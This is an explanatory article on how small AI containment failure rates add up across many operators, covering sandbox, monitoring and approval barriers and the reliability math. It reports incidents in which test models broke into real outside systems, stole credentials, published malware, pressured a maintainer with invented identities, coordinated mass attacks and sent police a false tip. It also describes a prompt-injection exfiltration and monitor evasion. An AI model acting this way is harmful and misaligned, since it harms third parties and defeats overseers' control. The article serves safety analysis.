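# How small containment failure rates add up across thousands of independently run AI deployments

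## What containment means when many operators run the same models

AI containment means keeping an AI model's actions within limits that people set. It relies on technical barriers, such as a closed network, and on human ones, such as requiring a person to approve an action before it happens. Thousands of companies, public bodies and individuals run AI models on systems they configure themselves. Many use the same few models, and each operator has some chance of letting a model act outside its limits.

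A *deployment* is one running installation of an AI model, with its tools, permissions and network access. Its *operator* is the organisation or person who runs it and sets its limits. The *fleet* is all the deployments under consideration, whoever runs them.

### The barriers around one coding agent

A software company might give a coding agent access to its code, the internet and credentials (the passwords and keys to its databases and cloud accounts). *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes such an agent as a language model with two layers of software around it. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back, and the scaffold gives the model particular tools. The agent plans a step, carries it out and reads the result before planning the next.

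The access that makes this agent useful would also let it delete a database or send the company's keys to a stranger. Anthropic's engineering report *How we contain Claude across products* describes three ways this could happen. A user may ask for something careless or malicious. The model may take a harmful action that nobody requested, often by getting around a restriction. Or an attacker may plant instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection.

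The company's hardest barrier is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which the agent's commands run. The sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets the agent read files, restricts its writing to the project folder and blocks network access by default. The file and network limits depend on each other, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains. An agent under an attacker's influence could send out private keys if the network were open, or break out of the sandbox and reach the network if the file system were open. OpenAI's Codex has a similar default. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes each task as running in its own container, with no access to the host machine's files or network.

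These barriers have a great advantage over the others because they hold whatever the model tries to do, but they still have gaps. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends blocking all outbound traffic except to vetted addresses, but data can still escape through a vetted address. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. An outside party showed that a malicious file could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's account key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account through the permitted address.

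Limited permissions reduce what an agent can do. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) sets out three tiers: reading only, editing and testing inside a sandbox, and full access, which includes credentials, the network and destructive commands and should require a person's approval. Keeping credentials out of the sandbox is a stronger protection still. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but asked it to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from a legitimate user, so the defences built into the model had nothing unusual to detect. Only blocking the connection or making the credentials file inaccessible would have stopped it.

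Monitoring is the next barrier. Claude Code has a mode in which a second model checks commands before they run. This check misses about 17% of "overeager" actions and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Many operators have something weaker. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that logging systems record what agents do but seldom prevent it, because prevention slows the agent down. Isolation can also hinder monitoring. For example, corporate security software could not inspect the virtual machine that contained Claude Cowork.

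Human approval becomes a less reliable barrier the more often people are asked for it. Users of Claude Code approved roughly 93% of the permission prompts they saw. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most requests may well have been harmless, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention to each prompt as the number grew. Sandboxing cut the number of prompts by 84%.

Finally, developers train models to respect limits and to ignore planted instructions. This training makes violations less likely but not impossible, so it works best with other barriers behind it. Monitoring also needs backup, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that weak or misconfigured security controls cannot provide it when monitoring fails. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its cybersecurity tests had relied largely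 on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when they needed several.

### Who holds which barrier

The same model can sit behind very different barriers, depending on who runs what.

A developer that hosts both the model and the tools controls almost everything. For example, code that Claude writes in the claude.ai chat service runs in a temporary container on Anthropic's infrastructure, and nothing runs on the customer's machine. The customer has few settings to get wrong, but the agent can do less because it can't access the customer's file system.

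Many operators instead use their own agent software to call a hosted model. The developer still trains the model, can screen the traffic that reaches it, and can withdraw it. Anthropic, for example, runs classifiers over the inputs and outputs of its generally released models to block prohibited cyber activity. After an export-control order in June 2026, it switched two models off worldwide, as The Next Web reported. But the operator decides which files, credentials and networks the agent can reach. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four large vendors and finds that only OpenAI supplies a ready-made sandbox as a platform service, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google mostly offer guidance for customers who build their own. Two operators using the same model can therefore have quite different containment. Claude Code falls between this arrangement and full hosting because Anthropic writes the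 agent software, but it runs on the user's machine with the user's settings.

An operator can also download a model whose developer has published its weights, the model's numerical parameters, and run it alone. Anthropic wrote in a July 2026 statement that guardrails are very difficult to apply to such models, that their use is hard to monitor and that nobody can withdraw the weights after release. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, likewise warns that people can use and modify open models with little oversight. But a model on local hardware needs no connection to a developer's servers, so a careful operator can cut it off from the internet completely, which would remove the permitted address through which files leaked from Claude Cowork.

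| Barrier | Developer hosts model and tools | Operator's software calls a hosted model | Operator runs published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox and network limits | Developer | Operator, sometimes with a vendor's sandbox | Operator |
| Permissions and credentials | Developer, plus the customer's choice of connected accounts | Operator | Operator |
| Monitoring | Developer | Developer for model traffic, operator for actions | Operator |
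| Human approval | Customer, within the developer's design | Operator | Operator |
| Model training | Developer | Developer | Developer before release, then anyone who modifies the model |
| Power to withdraw the model | Developer | Developer | Nobody, once copies are public |

### What counts as a containment failure

A *containment failure* occurs when a model acts on systems or people outside the limits set for it. Anthropic distinguishes a sandbox escape, in which a model exploits a flaw to get out, from a sandbox misconfiguration, in which somebody leaves a way out open. Both are containment failures if the operator meant the sandbox to be closed and the model acts on an outside system.

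Failures vary widely in seriousness, so it helps to sort them into four grades. The lowest is an *open barrier*, a missing or broken control that no model has yet exploited. This is strictly a hazard, and it becomes a containment failure only at the second grade, a *crossing*, when a model acts beyond its limits. The third is *outside harm*, which is damage to people or organisations other than the operator. The highest is *irreversible harm*.

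In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) assess reversibility in four steps: whether responders can contain the event, regain control, restore the technical systems and restore the affected society. An operator can replace a stolen password within minutes, but nobody can recall a medical record once strangers have copied it.

Most existing scales measure harm. MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, for instance, scores impacts from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), so a dangerous event can score low if it hurts no one. Gomez and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested their own reporting criteria against ten incidents. An exposed database on a platform for AI agents scored only 2 to 3 for the harm it had caused, although an attacker who exploited it could have raised the score to 4 or 5. California's SB 53 has the same gap, as Gomez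 and colleagues read it, because the removal of a model's weights from a developer's control counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Estimating failure rates requires counting less severe events too, because severe ones are too rare to give reliable estimates.

### Why a failure rate needs a unit

A *failure rate*, written *p*, is the chance of a containment failure per unit of exposure. The unit may be a run (one attempt at a task), a session (one stretch of work with a user) or an *operator-year* (one operator running a deployment for one year). The rate has no meaning without a stated unit and a definition of what counts as a failure.

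The failure rate for prompt injection depends heavily on whether it is measured per attempt or over many attempts. Anthropic reports that, on one benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases when they could adapt and try 100 times against the same defences. An operator whose agent reads a few trusted files faces a risk closer to the lower figure than one with a persistent attacker, whose risk is closer to 5–6%.

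The measured rate also depends on which population is sampled. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a language model to search real coding sessions for "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens checks on its work without permission. Severe cases appeared in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions from a public dataset and in 0.0% of 3,671 sessions from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce. Behaviour counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent or if it had serious consequences, so the 1.9% is not a rate of harm. Not every case would be a containment failure in the sense used here either, since an agent can delete a test without touching anything outside its project.

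The choice of denominator can change a failure rate by several orders of magnitude. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports unauthorised access to outside systems in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. Those six runs made up three incidents, or about one per 47,000 runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later search of 481 million transcripts found four cases, or about one in 120 million. The two counts cover largely the same events, but the smaller denominator includes only test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, so it is more useful for judging what happens when a path to the internet may be open.

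To convert a failure rate per run into a yearly rate for each operator, we need to know how often that operator runs its agent. As an illustration, if the one-in-23,500 rate applied to everyone, an operator with 100 runs a year would expect one failure in 235 years, and an operator with 100,000 runs a year would expect about four every year.

A failure rate measured in tests may not carry over to ordinary use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how OpenAI's agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose and telling it a false one shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. For these models and tasks,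 test results would overstate the failure rate in production, but that is no reason to expect tests of other models or tasks to err in the same direction.

### From one operator to the fleet

Even if every operator measured its failure rate properly and found it low, the fleet as a whole might not be safe. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that near-perfect behaviour may not be enough, because even a very small failure rate produces many failures over millions of uses. This is plainly right about the number of failures, but the danger also depends on how bad they are and whether they spread beyond the deployment where they start.

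Some containment failures harm people outside the operator's organisation, who may have no contract with the operator and no way to inspect its barriers. In one of the July incidents, for example, a Claude model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. Reid and colleagues similarly argue that as agents cross more boundaries to deal with other organisations' agents, any one organisation's controls are less able to address the resulting failures.

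A copied model would be a more lasting problem. If someone stole a model's weights, the thief could run it without the developer's monitoring, and the developer could not switch the copy off. If a model copied itself to outside machines, one failure could grow into many, which is the second part of Großmann's argument about scale. Somani and colleagues add that containment measures may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. These remain warnings about what could happen. In the three incidents it reported in July, Anthropic found no case of Claude copying itself out or deliberately trying to escape.

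Most known failures have been far milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a fee or access token to reach data, used link-shortening services to avoid a limit on fetching pages, and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. The July incidents were more serious, but the harm was limited because the models were pursuing a narrow test exercise and the public registry removed the malicious package after about an hour. The victims' vigilance contributed less. The models entered the systems of three organisations, and neither of the two that Anthropic had reached when it published its report had noticed the intrusion.

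## How small independent risks add up

If each of 10,000 operators has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a containment failure in a year, the chance that at least one has a failure that year is about 63%. *Narrative visualizations*, a 2025 study of how to present such risks, cites earlier findings that people on average underestimate risks that accumulate. It adds that the total can look so implausible that people distrust the data.

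### The chance of at least one failure

It is easiest to start with the chance that nothing goes wrong. An operator with a yearly failure rate of p has a chance of 1 − p of getting through the year without a failure. Suppose a second operator has the same rate, and that a failure at one makes a failure at the other neither more nor less likely. The two are then independent, and the chance that both get through is (1 − p) × (1 − p). For N operators it is (1 − p)^N. Since the year must bring either no failure or at least one,

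chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 0.0001 and N at 10,000, the chance of no failure is 0.9999^10,000, or about 0.37, which leaves about 0.63.

This rule of multiplication dates back to the beginning of reliability engineering. The team behind Germany's V-1 missile developed what was probably the first reliability model during the Second World War, according to a US Department of Defense handbook. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, calls the modern version the series model, after a circuit in which the current stops as soon as one component fails. The model assumes that components fail independently, that the whole system fails when the first component does, and that the engineer knows how reliable each component is.

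Independence is often doubtful for AI deployments because they share models, suppliers and attackers. The second assumption, that one failure means the whole fleet has failed, is more a choice about what to count. A fleet keeps working when one operator has a failure, so the chance of at least one failure matters most when even one would be too many, such as when it would cause irreversible harm. For minor containment failures, the expected number is more informative.

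A simpler formula shows what drives the result. The natural logarithm of 1 − p is −p − p²/2 − p³/3 and so on, which is almost exactly −p when p is small. The chance of no failure, (1 − p)^N, is therefore close to e^(−Np), where e is about 2.718, and

chance of at least one failure ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

For 10,000 operators, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure per year, the exact formula gives 63.214% and the approximation gives 63.212%. The approximation depends only on the number of operators times their failure rate, Np, which is the expected number of failures per year. The table keeps p at 1 in 10,000 and varies the number of operators.

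| Operators | Expected failures a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

In a small fleet, the chance of at least one failure in a year nearly equals the expected number of failures. In a larger fleet, the chance is noticeably lower than the expected number, because a year with three failures still counts as only one year with a failure. When we expect one failure a year, about 37% of years have none, 37% have exactly one, 18% have two and 8% have three or more. The chance can never exceed the expected number, even if the failures are not independent.

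The same arithmetic applies in everyday AI engineering. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a training process in which a model's programs are tested on remote machines that sometimes return no result. If 2% of tests fail in this way and each program needs 30 tests, 45.5% of correct programs will lose at least one result. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) instead calculates the expected number of failures by multiplying a model's failure probability per query by the number of queries. It finds that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures once they are widely used. The forecast also depends on whether "failure" includes only harmful answers or also missing refusals and gibberish.

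Many safety engineers would be satisfied with a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil risk assessor estimates that the highest single risk that industry routinely accepts is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death a year, about the same as the average American's risk of dying in a car crash. But this limit applies to one hazard, and the essay acknowledges that it leaves out the combined effect of many. An operator with the same rate of containment failure would wait 10,000 years on average for its first one, so the risk would look negligible to that operator. A fleet of 10,000 such operators would average one failure a year.

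### The same calculation for laboratories

*The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) applies the formula to containment, estimating how likely a dangerous virus was to escape from at least one of the laboratories that might study it. The estimate starts from a US government report of four undetected or unreported infections among laboratory workers between 2004 and 2010. An average of 292 registered laboratories operated during those seven years, for a total of 2,044 laboratory-years, so the rate was about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Klotz and Sylvester consider this an underestimate because the total includes laboratories at other safety levels than the one where the infections occurred.

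For ten laboratories working for ten years, the formula gives 1 − (1 − 0.002)^100, or 18%. As a worst case, Klotz and Sylvester also tried 2.4% a year, which raises the result to 91%. That rate came from the first official risk assessment for a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas, which put the chance of an escape at about 70% over 50 years. The government later lowered its estimate to 0.11% over 50 years, which makes the yearly rate roughly a thousandth of the original. A National Research Council committee rejected the new figure, partly because it relied on "overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human error rates". A disagreement of that size about p affects the result far more than the compounding does.

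The order of the steps also matters. Klotz and Sylvester multiply their 91% by a 30% chance that an escaped infection starts a pandemic, and get 27%. This is too low on their own assumptions, because a hundred laboratory-years at 2.4% would produce 2.4 escapes on average, each with its own 30% chance of starting a pandemic. If the work continued after a first escape, they should have multiplied 2.4% by 30% to get 0.72% per laboratory-year, then compounded that over the hundred laboratory-years to get 51%. Similarly, to estimate the chance of irreversible harm from an AI fleet, one should first multiply each operator's failure rate by the share of its failures that would cause such harm, and only then combine the operators.

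Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026) write in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* that the risk from one facility in one year is probably low but becomes much higher across many facilities and years. They add that biosafety assessments sometimes pay too little attention to the overall risk to society, as opposed to the risk at a single laboratory. An AI operator that assesses only its own deployment would also leave out the overall risk.

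### Working back from a limit

The formula also works in reverse. Suppose a regulator wants the chance of any failure in the fleet to be no more than q over Y years. N operators running for Y years make N × Y operator-years, and solving for p gives

p = 1 − (1 − q)^(1/(N × Y))

When q is small, this is close to q divided by the number of operator-years. A 1% limit for one year across 10,000 operators therefore requires an annual failure rate of about 1 in a million per operator. A 1% limit for ten years requires about 1 in 10 million, which is a thousand times stricter than the 1 in 10,000 that industry accepts for a single fatal hazard. Showing that a real operator meets such a standard is harder than calculating it.

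Even under a yearly limit, risk adds up over time. A fleet that stays exactly at 1% a year has a 9.6% chance of at least one failure over ten years. Small improvements achieve little when the fleet's risk is high to begin with. If all 10,000 operators cut their yearly rate from 10 in 100,000 to 7 in 100,000, the fleet's yearly chance of at least one failure would fall only from 63% to about 50%.

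The formula also works with runs in place of operators. If every run of an agent carries the same independent risk, 100 operators who each do 10,000 runs face the same total risk as 10,000 operators who each do 100 runs.

### When operators have different rates

Real operators will not all have the same rate. If operator 1 has rate p_1, operator 2 has rate p_2 and so on, the chance that none of them fails is still the product of their separate chances of getting through the year. The formula becomes

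chance of at least one failure = 1 − Π(1 − p_i)

where Π means "multiply together for every operator". The earlier approximation carries over, and gives 1 − e^(−S), where S is the sum of all the individual rates. One operator at 1 in 100 adds as much to S as 1,000 operators at 1 in 100,000. It would also use up an entire 1% yearly limit on its own, even if every other operator in the fleet were perfect.

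The approximation works well when every rate is small. For a single operator with a 50% chance of failure, it gives 39%, so the exact product is better if any rates might be that high.

If operators' failure rates are unequal but the average stays the same, the chance of at least one failure rises. When two operators each have a 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. When one has a 20% chance and the other has none, it is 20%. The expected number of failures is 0.2 in both cases, but the equal pair has a 1% chance of failing together, and a double failure still counts as only one year with a failure. The unequal pair can never fail together, so its failures are spread over more years.

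This holds for any number of operators, and the proof needs only the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. For numbers that are not negative, the geometric mean (multiply all N numbers and take the Nth root) is never larger than the ordinary average, and the two are equal only if all the numbers are the same. Apply this to the operators' chances of getting through the year, the values of 1 − p_i. Their ordinary average is 1 − m, where m is the average failure rate. So the Nth root of Π(1 − p_i) is at most 1 − m. Raising both sides to the power N gives

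Π(1 − p_i) ≤ (1 − m)^N

The real fleet is at least as likely to have a failure in a given year as a fleet of the same size in which every deployment has the average failure rate.

*The Poisson binomial distribution* (Tang and Tang, 2019) reviews research on such sums of unequal chances. A theorem by Wassily Hoeffding shows that, for a given average rate, the number of failures varies most from year to year when all the rates are equal. A fleet with unequal rates therefore has slightly fewer years with no failures, and slightly fewer with many, than a fleet with equal rates and the same average. This effect is minor when all the rates are low. Differences between the rates matter much more when deciding whose rate to reduce.

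Doubt about a rate that all operators share has the opposite effect from differences between operators, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose everyone's rate is either 2 in 10,000 or zero, and we think both are equally likely. The average is again 1 in 10,000, but the chance of at least one failure among 10,000 operators is half of 86%, or 43%, instead of 63%. Someone with several competing estimates of a shared rate should therefore calculate the fleet's chance of at least one failure under each estimate and then average the results.

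Unequal rates also make testing harder. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) apply the same product formula to language model queries instead of operators. They sampled the model's answers to each query to estimate how likely it was to produce a particular harmful output. They found that much of the risk often comes from the few highest-probability queries. A small test will usually miss these, so a deployment with a million queries has to allow for a one-in-a-million query that never appeared in testing.

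Jones and colleagues took the ten highest values in the test, fit a line to them on a suitable scale and extended it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the misuse risk among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. If operators differ as much as queries do, a survey of 100 operators could easily miss the few worst ones in a fleet of 10,000. Extending a line would help only if the worst operators followed a pattern as regular as the one Jones and colleagues found for queries.

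### A fleet with 100 weak operators

In a hypothetical fleet of 10,000 operators, 9,900 are strong and each have a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 a year, while 100 are weak and each have a rate of 1 in 100. The strong group would have an expected 0.099 failures a year and the weak group would have one, for a total of about 1.1. The weak operators make up 1% of the fleet and account for 91% of the expected failures.

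The chance of at least one failure in a year is 66.85%. If every operator had the fleet's average rate of about 1.1 in 10,000, the chance would be 66.68%, so the inequality proved above makes a difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point. Using the median operator's rate would produce a far larger error, because that operator is in the strong group, and a fleet made up entirely of such operators would have only about a 10% chance of at least one failure.

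The next table shows what different improvements would achieve.

| Change | Expected failures a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 67% |
| Halve the strong group's rate | 1.05 | 65% |
| Eliminate all failures in the strong group | 1.00 | 63% |
| Halve the weak group's rate | 0.60 | 45% |
| Bring the weak group to the strong group's level | 0.10 | 10% |

Halving the failure rate at the 9,900 strong organisations would take enormous effort and barely change the result. Even perfect containment at all of them would help less than halving the rate at the other 100. The strong group becomes the main concern only after the weak group has caught up, because the strong group then accounts for almost all of the remaining 10%.

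How far this applies to real fleets depends on how much higher the weak operators' failure rate is. In the example it is 1,000 times higher. If it were 100 times higher, the weak 1% of operators would account for about half of the expected failures, and if it were ten times higher, only 9%. As a rule of thumb, a weak minority accounts for most of the expected failures when the ratio of its failure rate to everyone else's is larger than the ratio by which they outnumber it. A group of 1% therefore needs a rate about 100 times higher, while a group of 10% needs one only nine times higher.

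An operator can be weak in this sense without being careless, because its yearly failure rate also depends on how many runs it does. Suppose every operator has a failure rate of 1 in a million per run. One with ten runs a year then has a yearly rate of 1 in 100,000, and one with 10,000 runs a year has a yearly rate of 1 in 100, as in the two groups above. The second operator would need better barriers than the first to reach the same yearly rate.

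### When the rate changes over time

These examples all assume that an operator's failure rate stays the same from year to year. But most of the danger may come right after something new is switched on, so that a system that has run for months without trouble adds very little further risk. If so, multiplying the first month's failure rate by 120 would overstate the risk over ten years.

There is good evidence for this pattern in other technologies. NIST describes a "bathtub curve" that engineers have repeatedly found in mechanical and electronic equipment. The failure rate starts high, falls quickly for several weeks or months, stays level for most of the equipment's life, and then rises as parts wear out. *Improving the reliability and availability of railway track switching*, a study of the machines that move railway points, found that failures were concentrated early in life and that a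 constant failure rate fit the data poorly for every type of machine. The newest type appeared to be the least reliable and the oldest the most reliable, which the study suggests may be because the data came from the period when the newest machines were still being introduced.

Risk also compounds when the rate changes from year to year. An operator avoids failure for ten years only if it avoids failure in each year, so its yearly chances of avoiding failure multiply, just as the chances of different operators do. The approximation 1 − e^(−S) still applies, but S is now the sum of every operator's rate in every year. If the rate changes continuously, the sum becomes the area under the curve of the rate over time, which NIST calls the cumulative hazard.

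The table applies this to 10,000 operators over ten years. In every row, each operator's failure rate in the first year is 1 in 100,000. The paths are illustrations, not estimates.

| Each operator's rate after the first year | Expected failures in ten years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Drops to a tenth and stays there | 0.19 | 17% |
| Falls by 20% every year | 0.45 | 36% |
| Stays the same | 1.0 | 63% |
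| Rises by 20% every year | 2.6 | 93% |

The objection therefore matters, because a sharp early peak reduces the ten-year risk from 63% to 17%. But the first row assumes that each operator installs its system once and never changes it. Operators of AI agents change models, connect new tools and grant new permissions, and any of these changes could bring back the early risk. If every operator made one change a year as risky as the original installation, the ten-year risk would return to at least 63%.

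Learning from failures also has limits. NIST reports a rule of thumb that when engineers analyse every failure and fix its cause, the failure rate falls in proportion to the operating time raised to a power between −0.3 and −0.6. With ten times as much operating time, the rate drops to between a half and a quarter of its earlier level, while the total number of failures grows to between 2.5 and 5 times what it was. This method also requires failures to study. An operator with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 a year will almost certainly never have one, so it has to learn from near misses and from what happens to other operators.

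The rate could also rise. A more capable model might escape a sandbox that contained its predecessor, and an operator that has come to trust its agent might give it more credentials. People can also review permission prompts less carefully when there are many of them. A low rate measured today could therefore understate the risk over ten years, just as a high rate measured during installation could overstate it.

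The sum can account for changes in the number of operators in the same way. If the fleet doubles every year while each operator's rate halves, the expected number of failures per year stays the same. Rapid growth also keeps the fleet inexperienced. If it doubles every year and nobody leaves, half of its operators are always in their first year, when an early peak in risk would affect them most.

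## What the AI containment incidents of 2026 show about failure rates

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that models had acted against real outside systems during testing. Their counts are probably the most direct evidence of the size of p. The failure rate calculated from them ranges from one in five runs to one in 69 million, depending on the denominator.

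### Anthropic's search through its own tests

After OpenAI disclosed a breakout on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents of unauthorised access, spread over six runs. All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and must break into a machine to find a hidden piece of information. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

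In four of those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious package that ran on 15 outside systems, then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

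Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this first search missed a batch of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for an outside review. Those runs had also had internet access, and they contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. That brought the total to seven runs.

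Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, logs from subagents and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

### AISI's tests and the attack on Hugging Face

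AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download the tools they needed. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

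Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 must account for the other nine runs with failures. Mythos 5 had 43 runs in total, so its failure rate was 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in one of its 35 runs, or 3%, and the other five models had no failures in their 44 runs.

OpenAI's models broke out of a closed environment. According to Anthropic's summary of the disclosure, several models exploited a previously unknown software flaw, then reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what the agents did. Two of the three work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and they spent six days at OpenAI. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them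 isolated from one another, but roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

### One set of failures, many possible rates

The table compares these counts with the denominators available from the three organisations' figures. For OpenAI, it uses a range of 20,000 to 90,000 for "tens of thousands".

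| Failures counted | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 runs of Mythos 5 at AISI | 43 runs of that model | 1 in 5 |
| 10 runs at AISI | 122 runs of all models | 1 in 12 |
| About 700 OpenAI agents in the attack | Tens of thousands launched | 1 in 30 to 1 in 130 |
| 6 runs at Anthropic | 141,006 runs with possible internet access | 1 in 23,500 |
| 7 runs at Anthropic | 9.2 million flagged transcripts | 1 in 1.3 million |
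| 7 runs at Anthropic | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million |

The highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of more than ten million. Even the three Anthropic rows, which describe almost the same events, differ by a factor of nearly 3,000.

The 141,006 runs are still the better basis for estimating how often a model crosses an open barrier. The 481 million transcripts show how much trouble arises across everything a developer does, but most of them could not have produced this kind of failure. They may also count one piece of work several times, since subagents have their own logs. We can't update the rate from the smaller set to seven in 141,006, because the seventh run came from the missed batch, and the rest of that batch would have to be added to the denominator too.

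Rates per run also don't account for how long the runs were. Anthropic's seven runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. An agent with that long to look for a way around an obstacle has many more chances to cross a limit than a coding assistant that finishes in ten minutes.

The fleet calculation needs a failure rate per operator-year, and the incidents look worst on that measure. Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI each had at least one containment failure in 2026, while METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. That is three operators out of four, but a 75% yearly rate does not generalize to thousands of ordinary businesses, because these four run unusually dangerous tests in large numbers and an operator with nothing to report has little reason to publish.

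### Several laboratories, one supplier

Another company, Irregular, built the exercises in which all four of Anthropic's incidents occurred. OpenAI (2026) reports that a misconfiguration in Irregular's test environment also gave OpenAI's models internet access. One model broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional target, then found and used credentials for the site. This closely resembles what Opus 4.7 did, so the two companies may have run the same faulty exercise. Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents involving other laboratories. One supplier's mistakes therefore caused containment failures at two leading AI developers.

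Failures with a common cause provide less information about the failure rate than independent ones. If the six runs in Anthropic's first count had been independent events, the upper end of a standard 95% confidence interval for the rate would be about six times the lower end. If we count three independent incidents, the upper end is 14 times the lower. If we count a single event, the supplier's error, the interval runs from about 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 5.6 million, a factor of 220. For predicting the next supplier's mistake, the 141,006 runs may therefore amount to one observation.

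The other two incidents are also clustered. AISI traces most of its 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent, which left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public. At OpenAI, the 700 attackers had met on a shared message board, where one agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Treating these as 700 separate failures makes little sense. The number could easily have been zero or several thousand if the first few agents had behaved differently.

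### Why ordinary deployments should have different rates

All these agents had instructions to attack something. A model asked to break into a computer that finds one it can break into is in a very different position from a model asked to tidy a spreadsheet. Anthropic adds that cybersecurity tests reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles.

Some of the tasks were also impossible. Wijk and colleagues found that the OpenAI agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks with no legitimate solution. At AISI, a mistake in the prompt led some agents to believe that they could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. These problems don't explain all the misbehavior, because other AISI agents misbehaved even with the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

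Anthropic and AISI also ran their tests without the classifiers that block prohibited cyber activity in released models, because they wanted to measure what the models could do. For all these reasons, an ordinary business should expect a much lower rate than AISI's one in twelve.

But some differences point the other way. Anthropic ran its exercises on dedicated infrastructure with no access to customer data, whereas a working agent may have the passwords to its operator's accounts. The exercises also did not include prompt injection by an outside attacker.

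Models also overstep in tasks unrelated to hacking. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). When it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it sent the police a tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. The tip ended up in spam, and nobody investigated it.

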